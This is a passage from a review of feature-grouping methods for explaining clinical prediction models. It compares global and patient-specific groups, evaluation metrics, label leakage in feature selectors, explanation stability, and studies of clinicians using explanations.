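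Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a basic flaw in Shapley values. They could also be seen as a correct answer to a different question, which is how this example differs from the whole population, including examples where $x_3$ does matter. But a clinician who asks why a surgical patient was flagged probably doesn't want the answer to include how the model treats medical patients.

### When patients share one structure

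Now suppose P's formula applies to everyone. The groups {a, b} and {c} are then right for every patient with all three findings, and any variation between these patients is error. If a method finds the right groups for 90% of them and its errors are independent, nearly a fifth of pairs of these patients will get different groups. A clinician who compared two such patients might look for a medical explanation that doesn't exist. Pooling removes most of this error, since the most common grouping among 100 patients would almost certainly be the right one.

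iSHAP's switch to three single features for a patient without finding $a$ isn't noise, but it doesn't make the fixed grouping wrong either. No interaction crosses its boundaries for this patient, so it is only less concise than it could be.

Large differences between patients' explanations therefore don't prove that the patients need different groups. In a medical insurance model that Oh analysed, smoking had a large effect by itself, plus an interaction effect that changed sign at a body mass index of 30. Smokers above and below that threshold need different explanations, but a fixed group of smoking and body mass index would fit both, with only its score changing. The case for instance-wise groups is strongest when one feature interacts with different features in different instances, as $b$ does in P and Q.

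### Matching groups across patients

Instance-wise groups must be matched across patients because their numbering is arbitrary. In the group Interpreter, for example, swapping the first and second rows of a patient's membership matrix leaves every feature's group sum unchanged, so minimizing the rebuilding error does not train the network to number groups consistently.

One solution is to match groups by their members, which Moradi suggests for comparing groupings from different subpopulations. An algorithm finds the pairing with the largest total overlap (the number of features two groups share, divided by the number of distinct features across both). For P and Q, it would match {a, b} with {a} and {c} with {b, c}, each with an overlap of 1/2. But this matches P's interacting pair with a single feature from Q, and the average score in each match is 7.5, which doesn't describe either patient.

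Matching groups by their role instead would put {a, b} with {b, c}, as the interacting pair in each patient, and {c} with {a}. The averages would then be 10 and 5, which are correct for both patients, but "the interacting pair" would no longer be a fixed set of measurements that a hospital could monitor. *Sum-of-Parts* could label its groups as voids and clusters because cosmologists already had those categories and a way to recognise them. Clinical findings would need similar categories.

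Another option is to score every example on one shared set of groups. *L2GTX* (2026), a method for explaining models of time series, records how important each of its global clusters is for each example. It then picks a few examples to represent the dataset. At each step it takes the example that adds the most important clusters not yet covered, until it reaches the user's limit. A hospital could use a similar procedure to choose which patients' explanations to review. The shared clusters make the examples comparable, but they are still a global grouping, so they could hide the difference between P and Q.

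### Which questions each kind can answer

A global grouping shows how much each standard group of findings contributed to a patient's prediction. An instance-wise grouping can also show which findings acted together for that patient. If its groups are right, the instance-wise explanation is more useful for predicting what would happen if one finding changed.

Fixed groups make it simpler to summarize what the model relies on overall, because their scores can be averaged directly. Across P and Q, {a, b} averages 10 and {c} averages 5. Instance-wise groups can be summarized without matching groups across patients, by counting how often each pair of features shares a group. Here, $a$ and $b$ share a group in half of the patients, $b$ and $c$ in the other half, and $a$ and $c$ in none. Moradi uses a table of this kind to compare repeated runs of one method, but the same calculation works across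 patients. An institution could learn from it that $b$ is grouped with $a$ in some patients and with $c$ in others, but not how much either pair adds to the risk.

Neither kind of grouping reliably shows whether two patients are alike. Fixed groups give every patient a list of scores in the same order, so software can easily measure the distance between two patients. Under groupShapley, that distance is zero for P and Q, even though they would respond differently to treatment of $c$ if the model is right. Instance-wise partitions can also be compared, for instance by counting the pairs of features that are together in both partitions or apart in both. P and Q agree on only one of the three pairs, since both partitions separate $a$ and $c$. However, two patients can have identical partitions and very different scores, so a good comparison would use both partitions and scores.

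### One grouping per subpopulation

A compromise is to divide patients into subpopulations and use one grouping for each. *VINE* (2019) introduced the term "regional explanations" for descriptions of how a model behaves in one part of the data. It points out that nobody could realistically debug a model by reading explanations of ten random records out of 100,000. But Xu and colleagues object to global explanations because a single summary is hard to create for a model with many interactions. For P and Q, a regional grouping would use {a, b} and {c} in P's context, and {a} and {b, c} in Q's.

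A hospital may not know which contexts matter. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, propose a method called GADGET that searches for them. It works in three steps:

1. For each patient and each feature of interest, GADGET varies the feature and records how the prediction changes. This gives a curve, which it centres to remove the effects of other features alone.
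2. It measures how much the patients' curves differ. For feature $j$ at value $x_j$ in region $A$, the measure is $\sum_{i \in A} \bigl(h_j^{(i)}(x_j) - \bar{h}_j(x_j)\bigr)^2$, where $h_j^{(i)}$ is patient $i$'s curve and $\bar{h}_j$ is the region's average curve.
3. It tries possible cut-offs on each candidate feature, splits the patients where this reduces the total most, and repeats the process in each part.

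Without interactions, all the centred curves for a feature would be identical, so the sum in step 2 measures only interactions. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will reduce it to zero if the candidates include every feature that interacts with the features of interest. In one test, the outcome rose as $x_1$ increased if $x_3$ was positive, and fell if $x_3$ was negative. The average curve for $x_1$ was almost flat, as if $x_1$ had no effect. GADGET made one split, at about $x_3 = 0$, and recovered both slopes.

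GADGET removes every interaction, though, so no features are left to group. With a later method, *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), the analyst can keep interacting pairs together by ignoring pairwise interactions and splitting only to reduce those among three or more features. One example in the paper has the same form as P and Q. The model is $x_1 + 0.7x_1x_2$ when $x_3$ is at least 0, and $-x_1 + 0.7x_1x_4$ otherwise. Using 2,000 samples, GRANITE split the data at $x_3 = 0$, so $x_1$ is paired with $x_2$ in one region and with $x_4$ in the other.

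The right split isn't always clear. In the model for P and Q, splitting on the context removes all three-way interactions, but so does splitting on finding $b$. The second split would give regions where $a$ and $c$ each interact with the context, which is accurate but less natural for a clinician. GADGET lets the analyst choose which features it can split on, so a hospital could restrict it to features such as age, ward or recent surgery.

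### How many regions are needed

More regions leave fewer interactions unexplained but give people more to read. Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on bike rental data by comparing two estimates of each feature's effect, one that includes interactions and one that leaves them out. For a model made of decision trees, one level of splits left 30% of the original disagreement between the two estimates, two levels left 12% and three left 4%. Three levels can produce eight regions. On data from a simulated robot arm with eight joints, GRANITE needed eight regions to reduce all interactions, which would give people 64 curves to read. It returned four regions when pairwise interactions were allowed to remain.

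These data have some abrupt changes, such as between working days and weekends. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly changing effects may require many regions. Clinical risk often changes gradually with age or kidney function, and a cut-off would give different explanations to two nearly identical patients on either side of it.

Regions can also be combined with fixed groups. GRANITE does this for a model of diabetes progression trained on 354 patients, with age and sex in one group, body mass index and blood pressure in a second, and six blood measurements in a third. Across all patients, the group containing body mass index and blood pressure was slightly more important than the blood measurements. Among patients with a low body mass index, the blood measurements were by far the most important group, and body mass index and blood pressure usually mattered least.

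Part of that reversal probably comes from how the score is calculated. It measures how much of the variation in predictions a group accounts for, and body mass index can't account for much variation among patients who all have a low body mass index. The researchers give a similar warning about the bike data, where "working day" has no importance within regions because GRANITE has already used it to define them. An institution that reads only the regional scores could therefore miss the feature that divides its patients into regions.

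### Finding regions from explanations

Amoukou and Brunel form regions by clustering explanations instead of splitting on features. Their method, R-LOCO, trains one model on all the features and then, for each feature, another model without it. For every example, it scores each feature by how much leaving it out worsens the prediction. It then clusters examples with similar scores and gives each example the average scores of its cluster.

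R-LOCO was tested on three synthetic models to see whether it could find the features that matter in each region. The first is the model with $x_6$ described above, and the second is similar but has curved effects. In the third, one feature determines whether $x_1x_2$ or $x_4x_5$ contributes to the output, and another does the same for $x_6x_7$ and $x_9x_{10}$. The table shows the percentage of relevant features that each method ranked at the top.

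| | Sums | Curved effects | Different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| The same scores for every example | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley values | 41 | 30 | 44 |

The third model is the most relevant to grouping and the hardest for R-LOCO. R-LOCO scores 67% on it, but 94% when given the true regions, so most of its errors come from failing to find those regions. Even this model doesn't require different groups in different regions. Its four pairs never share a feature, so one fixed partition fits every region.

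The first score for Shapley values looks too low. If relevant features get three quarters of their value and irrelevant ones a quarter, as calculated above, exact Shapley values should rank about 80% of the relevant features at the top. R-LOCO's real advantage on that model is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

Even so, P and Q illustrate why it matters which explanations are clustered. Their Shapley values are identical, so clustering these could not separate them. A clustering method could tell them apart by the effects of removing each finding, which are 10, 10 and 5 for P and 5, 10 and 10 for Q. Consistent with this, Amoukou and Brunel found that on a diabetes dataset, clustering Shapley values was no better than using them without clustering, while R-LOCO did better than both.

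R-LOCO can't separate two regions if omitting each feature increases the squared error by the same amount in both. This happens, for example, if a model outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative. Amoukou and Brunel suggest also recording the direction in which each omission moves the prediction, which would fix this case. Moradi warns that subpopulations found in one set of patients may not transfer to another, and recommends checking them at other sites and in later periods.

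## How can one tell whether a grouping is right?

Calling a grouping right can mean that it matches a known structure, reflects what the model uses, stays the same across repeated analyses, or makes sense to an expert. A grouping that meets one of these criteria may fail another. For example, groups based on organ systems make sense to clinicians and never change, but they may separate features that the model combines. Groups that accurately reflect a flawed model may look wrong to a clinician.

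### Matching known groups

The score that Imrie and colleagues used for CompFS is based on the Jaccard index, the number of features that two groups share divided by the number in either. With true groups $G_1, \dots, G_N$ and discovered groups $\hat{G}_1, \dots, \hat{G}_K$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\max(N,K)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \frac{|G_i \cap \hat{G}_j|}{|G_i \cup \hat{G}_j|}.$$

Suppose the true groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a method returns {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The best match for {1, 2} is {1, 2, 3}, with an index of 2/3. The best match for {3, 4} is {4}, with an index of 1/2. The score is the average of the two, 0.58.

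| Discovered groups | Score |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 0.58 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.50 |
| {1, 2} and {5, 6} | 0.50 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8} | 0.50 |

Very different mistakes can therefore lead to the same score of 0.5, so it helps to look at the groups as well.

The index also counts a near-copy of a relevant feature as wrong. If feature 5 is almost identical to feature 1, the group {5, 2} scores only 1/3 against {1, 2}, although the two groups carry nearly the same information. Many of the wrong features that CompFS selected in its test with correlated features were probably near-copies, so its score of 0.47 may understate how much relevant information it found.

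The bigger problem is that researchers know the true groups only when they have generated the outcome themselves, usually from independent features and a short rule. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tested its feature selection method first on independent, artificial features, then on real features from 30,000 credit card customers, including bills from consecutive months. Both tests generated outcomes from the same rules. For the three rules in which the relevant features vary between examples, the share of selected features that were irrelevant rose from 3–4% with the artificial features to 28–39% with the real ones.

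This method selects single features, but there is little reason to expect grouping to be easier. A hospital could run the same kind of test on its own patients' records, using an outcome generated from a rule it chose. Success would still only show that the method can find rules of that kind.

### Adding and removing groups

To test whether groups reflect what a model uses, an analyst can add or remove features and compare the change in the model's output with the change that the group scores predict. *Sum-of-Parts* defines the insertion error for a set of features $S$ as

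$$\Bigl| f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i \Bigr|,$$

where $x_S$ keeps the features in $S$ and sets the rest to 0, and $\alpha_i$ is the score of group $G_i$. A group's score counts only if all its members are in $S$. The deletion error works the other way. It starts from the full record and compares the fall in output with the total score of the groups that have lost a member.

The table again uses the model $10ab + 5c$ and a patient with all three findings. It shows the sum of the insertion errors over all eight sets of findings, calculated using Shapley values with the groups as players.

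| Groups and scores | Total insertion error |
|---|---|
| {a, b} 10, {c} 5 | 0 |
| {a} 5, {b} 5, {c} 5 | 20 |
| {a, c} 10, {b} 5 | 20 |
| {a, b, c} 15 | 25 |

Putting all features in one group gives the largest error in the insertion test, but a squared error of 0 in iSHAP's objective. The two differ because the insertion test also includes cases where only part of a group is present.

With 97 features there are far too many sets to check, so practical tests usually check only one sequence of them. A deletion test removes groups in order, from highest score to lowest, and records how quickly the prediction changes. An insertion test adds them to a blank record in the same order. Removing a large group tends to change the prediction more, so a fair comparison between two groupings has to remove the same number of features from each.

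Different tests of this kind can rank different explanations as best. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that interactions between groups cause these disagreements. Without such interactions, one explanation is best on every faithfulness metric they consider. That is a good reason to put interacting features in the same group, but it can't be the only criterion, because putting every feature in one group would also eliminate interactions between groups.

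All these tests run the model on altered records, and its output may be uninformative when a record is unlike any in its training data. The brain tumour model switched to "healthy" when researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, so even correct groups would do badly on a deletion test. Removing correlated features together helps, since no near-copy of the missing value is left in the record, but most clinical groups are also correlated with each other, so the remaining values can still be inconsistent with the removal.

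Training a new model on the altered records avoids this problem but, like retraining without a group, does not test the hospital's own model. If the masks differ between patients, the new model can also learn to predict the answer from the masks themselves.

### Masks that give away the answer

Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two monitors reads high, and each monitor independently reads high half the time. Either reading alone carries no information about the alarm, so a good explanation needs both. But a selector that receives both readings can show monitor 1 alone when the alarm sounds and monitor 2 alone when it doesn't. A predictor trained with this selector can then ignore the readings and reach 100% accuracy on masked records by checking which monitor is visible, even though the explanation doesn't show that the alarm depends on both readings.

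*Have We Learned to Explain?* proves that training can favour this kind of code. The best solution selects at most one feature per example if the features fully determine the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every selected feature.

The researchers propose detecting such codes with EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random masks that keep each feature with 50% probability. These masks carry no information about the class, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from them. In the alarm example, it would be right only half the time. In a test on handwritten digits, L2X kept one pixel per image, and its own predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel. EVAL-X identified 11.4% from the same pixels, about as many as guessing among ten digits would. For INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

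REAL-X trains its own predictor on random masks too, so its selector has to find features that are informative in themselves. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. The researchers also trained the methods to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, about half of which were normal. On these, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 of the X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

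When there are many features, random masks give the predictor little training on small subsets. With 97 features, about 95% of the masks keep between 39 and 58, so the predictor almost never trains on anything like a five-feature explanation. The researchers found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained on each subset of features, but nobody could make that comparison for every subset of 97 features.

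### The feature that decides which others matter

Codes of this kind are especially likely to leave out a feature that determines which other features are relevant. *Have We Learned to Explain?* gives the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death if troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can give the predictor the heart imaging for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others, and the predictor can then infer the troponin result from which one it receives. The explanation omits troponin, although it matters for every patient.

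Ellinson and colleagues measured how often this happens with artificial data in which the sign of one feature determines which others matter. That determining feature is relevant to every example, but INVASE selected it in about 51% of them and L2X in about 58%. REAL-X selected it in every example, as did Hide&Seek in its median run. Hide&Seek replaces part of each feature's value with a random draw from the population, which looks like an ordinary value, instead of a fixed value such as 0, which a predictor can easily recognise as a sign that the feature is hidden. Impossible combinations of values could still reveal which features are hidden, but Hide&Seek selected the determining feature in over 99.4% of examples even when all the features had a correlation of 0.9.

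This omission is serious for instance-wise grouping. In the example of patients P and Q, the clinical context determines whether $b$ interacts with $a$ or with $c$. A method that left out the context would show that the two patients have different groups but not why.

### Two definitions of leakage

Ellinson and colleagues consider REAL-X free of leakage, but Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, conclude that it leaks. They prove that a selector leaks if changing a value that a mask hides can change the probability of selecting that mask.

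They tested this on ten yes/no features, where they could calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage for any number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, which all select features for each example, exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted the outcome perfectly from two features, although the outcome depended on five separate pairs, so perfect prediction without leakage would require at least five features.

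The disagreement about REAL-X seems to come from different definitions of leakage. Suppose an alert requires two findings, each independently present in half of all patients, and the explanation may show only one. REAL-X's selector has access to both. If one finding is absent, the selector can show that one, and the predictor correctly predicts no alert. If both are present, the selector has to show a present finding, and the predictor gives a 50% probability of an alert. The predictor isn't using a code, but anyone who knew how the selector worked could infer that the hidden finding is also present, because the selector would otherwise have shown its absence. By the stricter definition this is leakage, and Hide&Seek would generally leak too, because its selector also uses the whole record.

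Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR, reveals features in steps. Each choice depends only on the values already revealed and can't be undone. In the two-finding example, SUWR would check the same finding first for every patient, stop if that finding is absent, and otherwise reveal the other. Hu and colleagues' emergency department model chooses which feature groups to open in a similar way. On the artificial data with a deciding feature, SUWR always selected that feature and predicted more accurately than REAL-X, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90 against 0.75 to 0.84.

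The strict definition may be too strict for a clinic. Under it, a doctor who reads the whole record and then mentions only the decisive result is also leaking, yet that is often a good explanation. The risk is that the selector leaves out evidence against the prediction. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that this can happen when a method uses the predicted class to generate its explanation. The selected features can then make that class appear more likely than it is.

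A fixed grouping can't leak information about any one patient by itself, because it is the same for everyone. But if software chooses which of the fixed groups to show for each patient, that choice can leak information. With six organ systems, there are 15 ways to show two, more than enough to encode "high risk" or "low risk". iSHAP avoids this problem by creating its instance-wise partition after the prediction. The hospital's model never receives the partition, so it can't have learned a code from it.

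### Whether the groups stay the same

Many explanation methods use random sampling, so running them twice on the same patient can give different scores. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method 50 times on each example and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They then measure how far apart two features' distributions are:

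$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(x), q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x), q(x))\,dx}.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Conti and colleagues require a distance of at least 0.9. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the average scores must then be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

A set of top features can be stable even if their order isn't. Suppose four features have average scores of 10, 9.8, 9.6 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The order of the first three will change from run to run, but the fourth will almost always rank last. To test for this kind of stability, Conti and colleagues check whether the score of every feature in the top $k$ is far enough from the score of every feature outside it, and ignore distances within the set.

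They applied this test to LIME explanations of a random forest for 50 examples from each of four datasets. In a dataset about customers leaving a company, the top six features formed a separate set in about 60% of examples, but the top four did so in only about 30%. A display that always showed the top four would often leave out features with scores similar to those it showed. In a dataset about mobile phones, few examples passed the test for any number of top features.

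These sets contain the highest-scoring features, which need not interact or overlap in information. Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always gave the same arbitrary scores would be perfectly stable, as Conti and colleagues point out. More sampling also improves stability, as with SHAP, whose scores were almost identical from run to run on two of the datasets.

Other tests cover different sources of change. Moradi compares partitions from resampled data to measure whether global groups keep their members. Cheong and colleagues compare the ranks of features in patient-specific masks across five training runs, but don't check which features share a group. Conti and colleagues also review tests that alter a patient's data slightly and measure how much the scores change relative to the change in the inputs, the model's internal representation or its output. *Evaluating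 Groups of Features via Consistency, Contiguity, and Stability* (Kim, You and colleagues, 2024) includes stability among three formal criteria for groups, with images as the main example. Contiguity has no obvious equivalent for the columns of a patient record.

None of the studies of instance-wise grouping described so far reports how often two features grouped together for one patient stay together after a rerun or retraining, or how often similar patients get the same groups. Existing measures such as the adjusted Rand index could compare the groups from two runs. Comparing similar patients is harder, because a difference in their groups may be correct. Two patients with almost the same blood results should get different groups if one has just had surgery and the model treats surgical patients differently. The analyst needs independent evidence of where the model's behaviour changes before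 calling such a difference an error.

### Agreement with experts

Experts' opinions of groups are often informal, as with the reviewers who doubted that the group Interpreter's gene groups were meaningful. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, worked with specialists to turn such judgements into a score. Their six datasets cover maps of the universe's mass, supernovae, politeness, emotion, chest X-rays and gallbladder surgery. The score starts from $A(g)$, which measures how well a group $g$ agrees with expert knowledge. Each feature $j$ gets the average over the $n_j$ discovered groups that contain it,

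$$a_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{g \ni j} A(g),$$

or 0 if it belongs to no group. The overall score is the average of $a_j$ over all features. For the two medical datasets, $A$ is the group's Jaccard index with the most similar expert group. If experts recognise {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a method returns only {1, 2, 3}, the first three features get 2/3 each and the fourth gets 0, for a score of 0.5.

The chest X-ray dataset has 28,868 images labelled for 14 kinds of abnormality. Its expert groups are 14 anatomical structures, such as the heart and the left collarbone. Jin and colleagues couldn't find a dataset with both diagnoses and outlines of the anatomy, so they used a pretrained model to draw the outlines. The surgery dataset has 1,015 video images in which surgeons marked the liver, the gallbladder and the area around the bile duct. Surgeons need to identify these structures before they cut,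 because injuring the bile duct can be fatal.

| | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 |
| Segment Anything, a large image segmentation model | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| Archipelago, which looks for interactions | 0.327 | 0.215 |
| Clustering of image regions by a neural network's features | 0.284 | 0.263 |
| Quickshift, which merges similar neighbouring pixels | 0.266 | 0.342 |
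| Random groups | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Square patches | 0.033 | 0.100 |

Most methods did much better than random groups, but none came close to a perfect score of 1. On the surgery images, a single group containing every pixel outscored all of them. The Jaccard index between the whole image and an expert region is the region's share of the image, so this group's score of 0.465 means that the largest region covers about 46% of the image on average. A grouping can therefore score high without giving a surgeon any information. On the mass maps, the methods scored almost the same, with random groups at 0.551 and the best method at 0.559.

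Even a perfect score would not show that the model uses the groups. A method could outline both lungs exactly while the model bases its diagnosis on a label in the corner of the X-ray. An explanation that correctly highlighted the label would score badly, although it would be far more useful to a hospital checking the model.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree and that their expert groups are not exhaustive. *T-FIX* (2025) extends the approach to written explanations. Neither benchmark establishes what the expert groups should be for a table of laboratory results and vital signs, which can reasonably be grouped by organ system, redundancy or interaction.

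## What do studies of clinicians show about grouped and patient-specific explanations?

A benchmark can test whether feature groups match expert opinion, but not whether they help a clinician decide what to do. Studies of clinicians come closer to testing this, though they measure several outcomes. Trust is how willing clinicians say they are to rely on a model. Understanding is how well they can follow the model or its explanation, which most studies measure by asking them. Acceptance is how often they follow the model's advice, and decision quality is how often they decide correctly. An explanation can increase trust, understanding and acceptance and still make decisions worse.

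### Requests for grouped features

The most direct evidence on grouping comes from a small interview and design study, *Explainable recommendation* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 24 doctors and pharmacists with experience of screening prescriptions (checking that they suit the patient). They built a mock-up of a system that recommends confirming or rejecting each prescription and explains why.

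Sixteen participants thought aloud while they worked through ten cases each, some with wrong recommendations. They often skipped explanations that looked long or seemed to repeat what they already knew. Some looked in the explanations only for evidence that supported their first impression.

In two design sessions, the other eight participants sketched the explanations they would like to have. Six combined related features so that each group would have a single importance score. One wanted a single value for everything about a patient's smoking, and another wanted one for transmitted diseases. They asked for default groups, such as patient history and laboratory tests, and for a way to create their own.

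Default groups of this kind are global. Groups that clinicians make themselves could also be global, or a clinician could make new ones for one patient. Neither request is for an algorithm to choose groups separately for each patient, although the participants may not have known this was possible.

With user-made groups, two clinicians could see different scores for the same laboratory tests in the same patient, which the participants probably didn't expect. This could happen because a group's groupShapley score also depends on how the other features are grouped.

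Two participants also wanted to hide any feature with less than 15% influence. If a patient's smoking history is split across four features with 5% each, this filter would hide all of them, but it would keep a single smoking group with 20%. Software that offers both grouping and filtering should therefore group the features first.

The study measured preferences rather than decisions, and nobody used the grouped displays on real or simulated cases. Naiseh and colleagues acknowledge that only further testing could show whether their design ideas help clinicians judge when to trust the system.

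### Displays that already use groups

Some research systems already use fixed groups with patient-specific scores. *VBridge* (2021) presents a tool for explaining healthcare models that groups features as collaborating clinicians suggested. Clinicians see a list of features and groups, each with its contribution to the prediction. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) describes a dashboard that shows the predicted risk of chronic kidney disease for people with type 2 diabetes and lets clinicians filter the list of important features by disease group. These systems are further evidence that clinicians find such groups natural, but not that the groups improve care.

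*CHiRPE* (2026) comes closest to comparing grouped with ungrouped displays. Clinical experts rated several ways of presenting SHAP scores from a model that processes clinical text. They preferred all the new formats to the usual bar plots and heatmaps of individual words, and rated a symptom-level plot combined with a short written summary as the most interpretable.

It's unclear how much of this preference was due to grouping. Of 20 comments from the experts, six favoured graphs combined with text and four favoured concise formats, while only one asked for an overview across symptoms. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations of cancer risk on members of the public and medical students, and found that format often mattered more than content for comprehension and trust. A fair test of grouping would need the same format for both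 displays. Grouping may also help more with text than with hospital measurements, since a single word often means little out of context but a creatinine result is already meaningful to a doctor.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that instance-wise groups could make explanations harder to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to use explanations for three tasks: predicting a system's response, checking a suggested response, and working out whether a change to the inputs would make that response right or wrong. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did. Clinicians already know the concept of "kidney function", but an unnamed group of sodium, heart rate and age might be new to them, and an instance-wise method could produce a different group for the next patient. The experiment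 didn't test feature groups, so it is only indirect evidence that they would cause this problem.

No published experiment with clinicians seems to have compared global and instance-wise feature groups. The rest of the evidence is about explanations in general and bears on grouping only indirectly.

### One patient or the whole model

Clinicians seem to care more about explanations of individual outputs than of the whole model. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of health professionals' views. Twelve highlighted explanations of individual outputs, and six highlighted explanations of the whole model. Professionals wanted to know which features mattered to an individual output, how certain the model was and what had happened in similar cases. They also wanted to know the model's overall decision rules and when it was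 likely to be wrong.

These figures are numbers of studies that raised a topic, not numbers of clinicians who chose one kind of explanation. Most of the studies were qualitative, and not all the participants were clinicians. The review cites one study for both kinds of explanation, and the practitioners interviewed in it came from software and social media companies as well as healthcare.

A preference for single-case explanations is also not a preference for instance-wise groups, since fixed groups can explain single cases too.

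By contrast, in a small study reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians rated population-level SHAP plots higher than single-patient LIME explanations, with averages of 4.5 and 3.1 out of 5. One objection was that LIME was "too technical" for routine use. The two displays used different methods, so the difference in ratings may have more to do with LIME than with whether an explanation covers one patient or many.

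Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Explanations of single cases led to better performance in one study and more agreement with the model's advice in another. But the studies compared these explanations with information about the model's architecture and overall performance, which is very different from a population-level ranking of feature groups.

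The two kinds of explanation may also expose different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* observed how radiologists used several levels of explanation for a system that stages cancer from scans. One level let them check individual lesions, which exposed local errors but not faults in the system's overall staging logic. A more abstract level exposed those faults, but the radiologists found it hard to interpret, and it often undermined their trust. They most trusted the level closest to their own clinical reasoning. A hospital that chose which explanations to display by trust alone might therefore drop the level that exposes faults in the staging logic.

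### Why acceptance can rise while decisions get worse

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right for 80 of them. A clinician decides correctly by accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The table shows made-up results for three displays.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
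|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 4 | 64 | 76 |
| Explanation A | 66 | 14 | 80 | 72 |
| Explanation B | 72 | 2 | 74 | 90 |

With Explanation A, clinicians accept the most advice but make the fewest correct decisions. They accept six more pieces of correct advice, but also ten more that are wrong. Accepting wrong advice is harmful, but it would look like a success in a study that reported only total acceptance.

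Jackson and colleagues' review contains real examples of both patterns. It covers 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nineteen of these examined explanations, and 13 of the 19 measured how explanations affected performance, usually accuracy. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explained advice than with unexplained advice.

The results for trust and related attitudes were just as mixed. Four studies found an increase, three found a decrease and three found no effect. In two of the three studies that found a decrease, trust fell when the system explained wrong advice, which is what a good explanation should do.

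Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice in two studies and wrong advice in three, with one study finding both effects. The study in which single-case explanations improved performance was also one of the three in which clinicians accepted more wrong advice, so a display that helps on average can still do harm when the model is wrong.

We can learn little about the size of these effects by counting studies, and a study that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. It is also unclear how far the results apply to risk scores based on patient records. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, 12 used simulated AI systems and only two took place in real clinical settings. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together, so it is hard to tell why an explanation helped or failed.

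Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", in which clinicians accept advice only when it deserves it. This seems like the right standard for grouped explanations too. A short list of familiar groups could make good advice easier to follow, but could also make a wrong prediction look like sound clinical reasoning.

### Clinical explanations and SHAP

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions on written cases before and after seeing the system's advice, which came alone, with SHAP output or with a clinical explanation. Each version had six cases. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation. Those who reported higher trust, satisfaction and usability also tended to accept it more.

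This is good evidence that clinicians respond to explanations written in clinical terms. But the experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, not whether the final decisions were right. It also didn't isolate the effect of grouping, because a clinical explanation differs from SHAP output in several ways.

Clinicians can also like an explanation before they understand it. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP, and many felt that its explanations matched their experience. But the axis labels and units confused several of them at first, and one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most found the display intuitive after a brief explanation. A hospital that introduces group scores would need to explain at least as much, including what a group score of 10 means.

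In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations to a model's advice did not significantly change participants' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Most participants had already responded positively to the advice alone, so there may have been little room for improvement.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system with nine senior and seven junior clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. The researchers see it as a benefit that clinicians could verify the system's reasoning and base their confidence on that. But greater confidence could equally be a problem, because a clinician who is wrong may then be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. With only 16 participants,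 the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Scores, counterfactuals and rules

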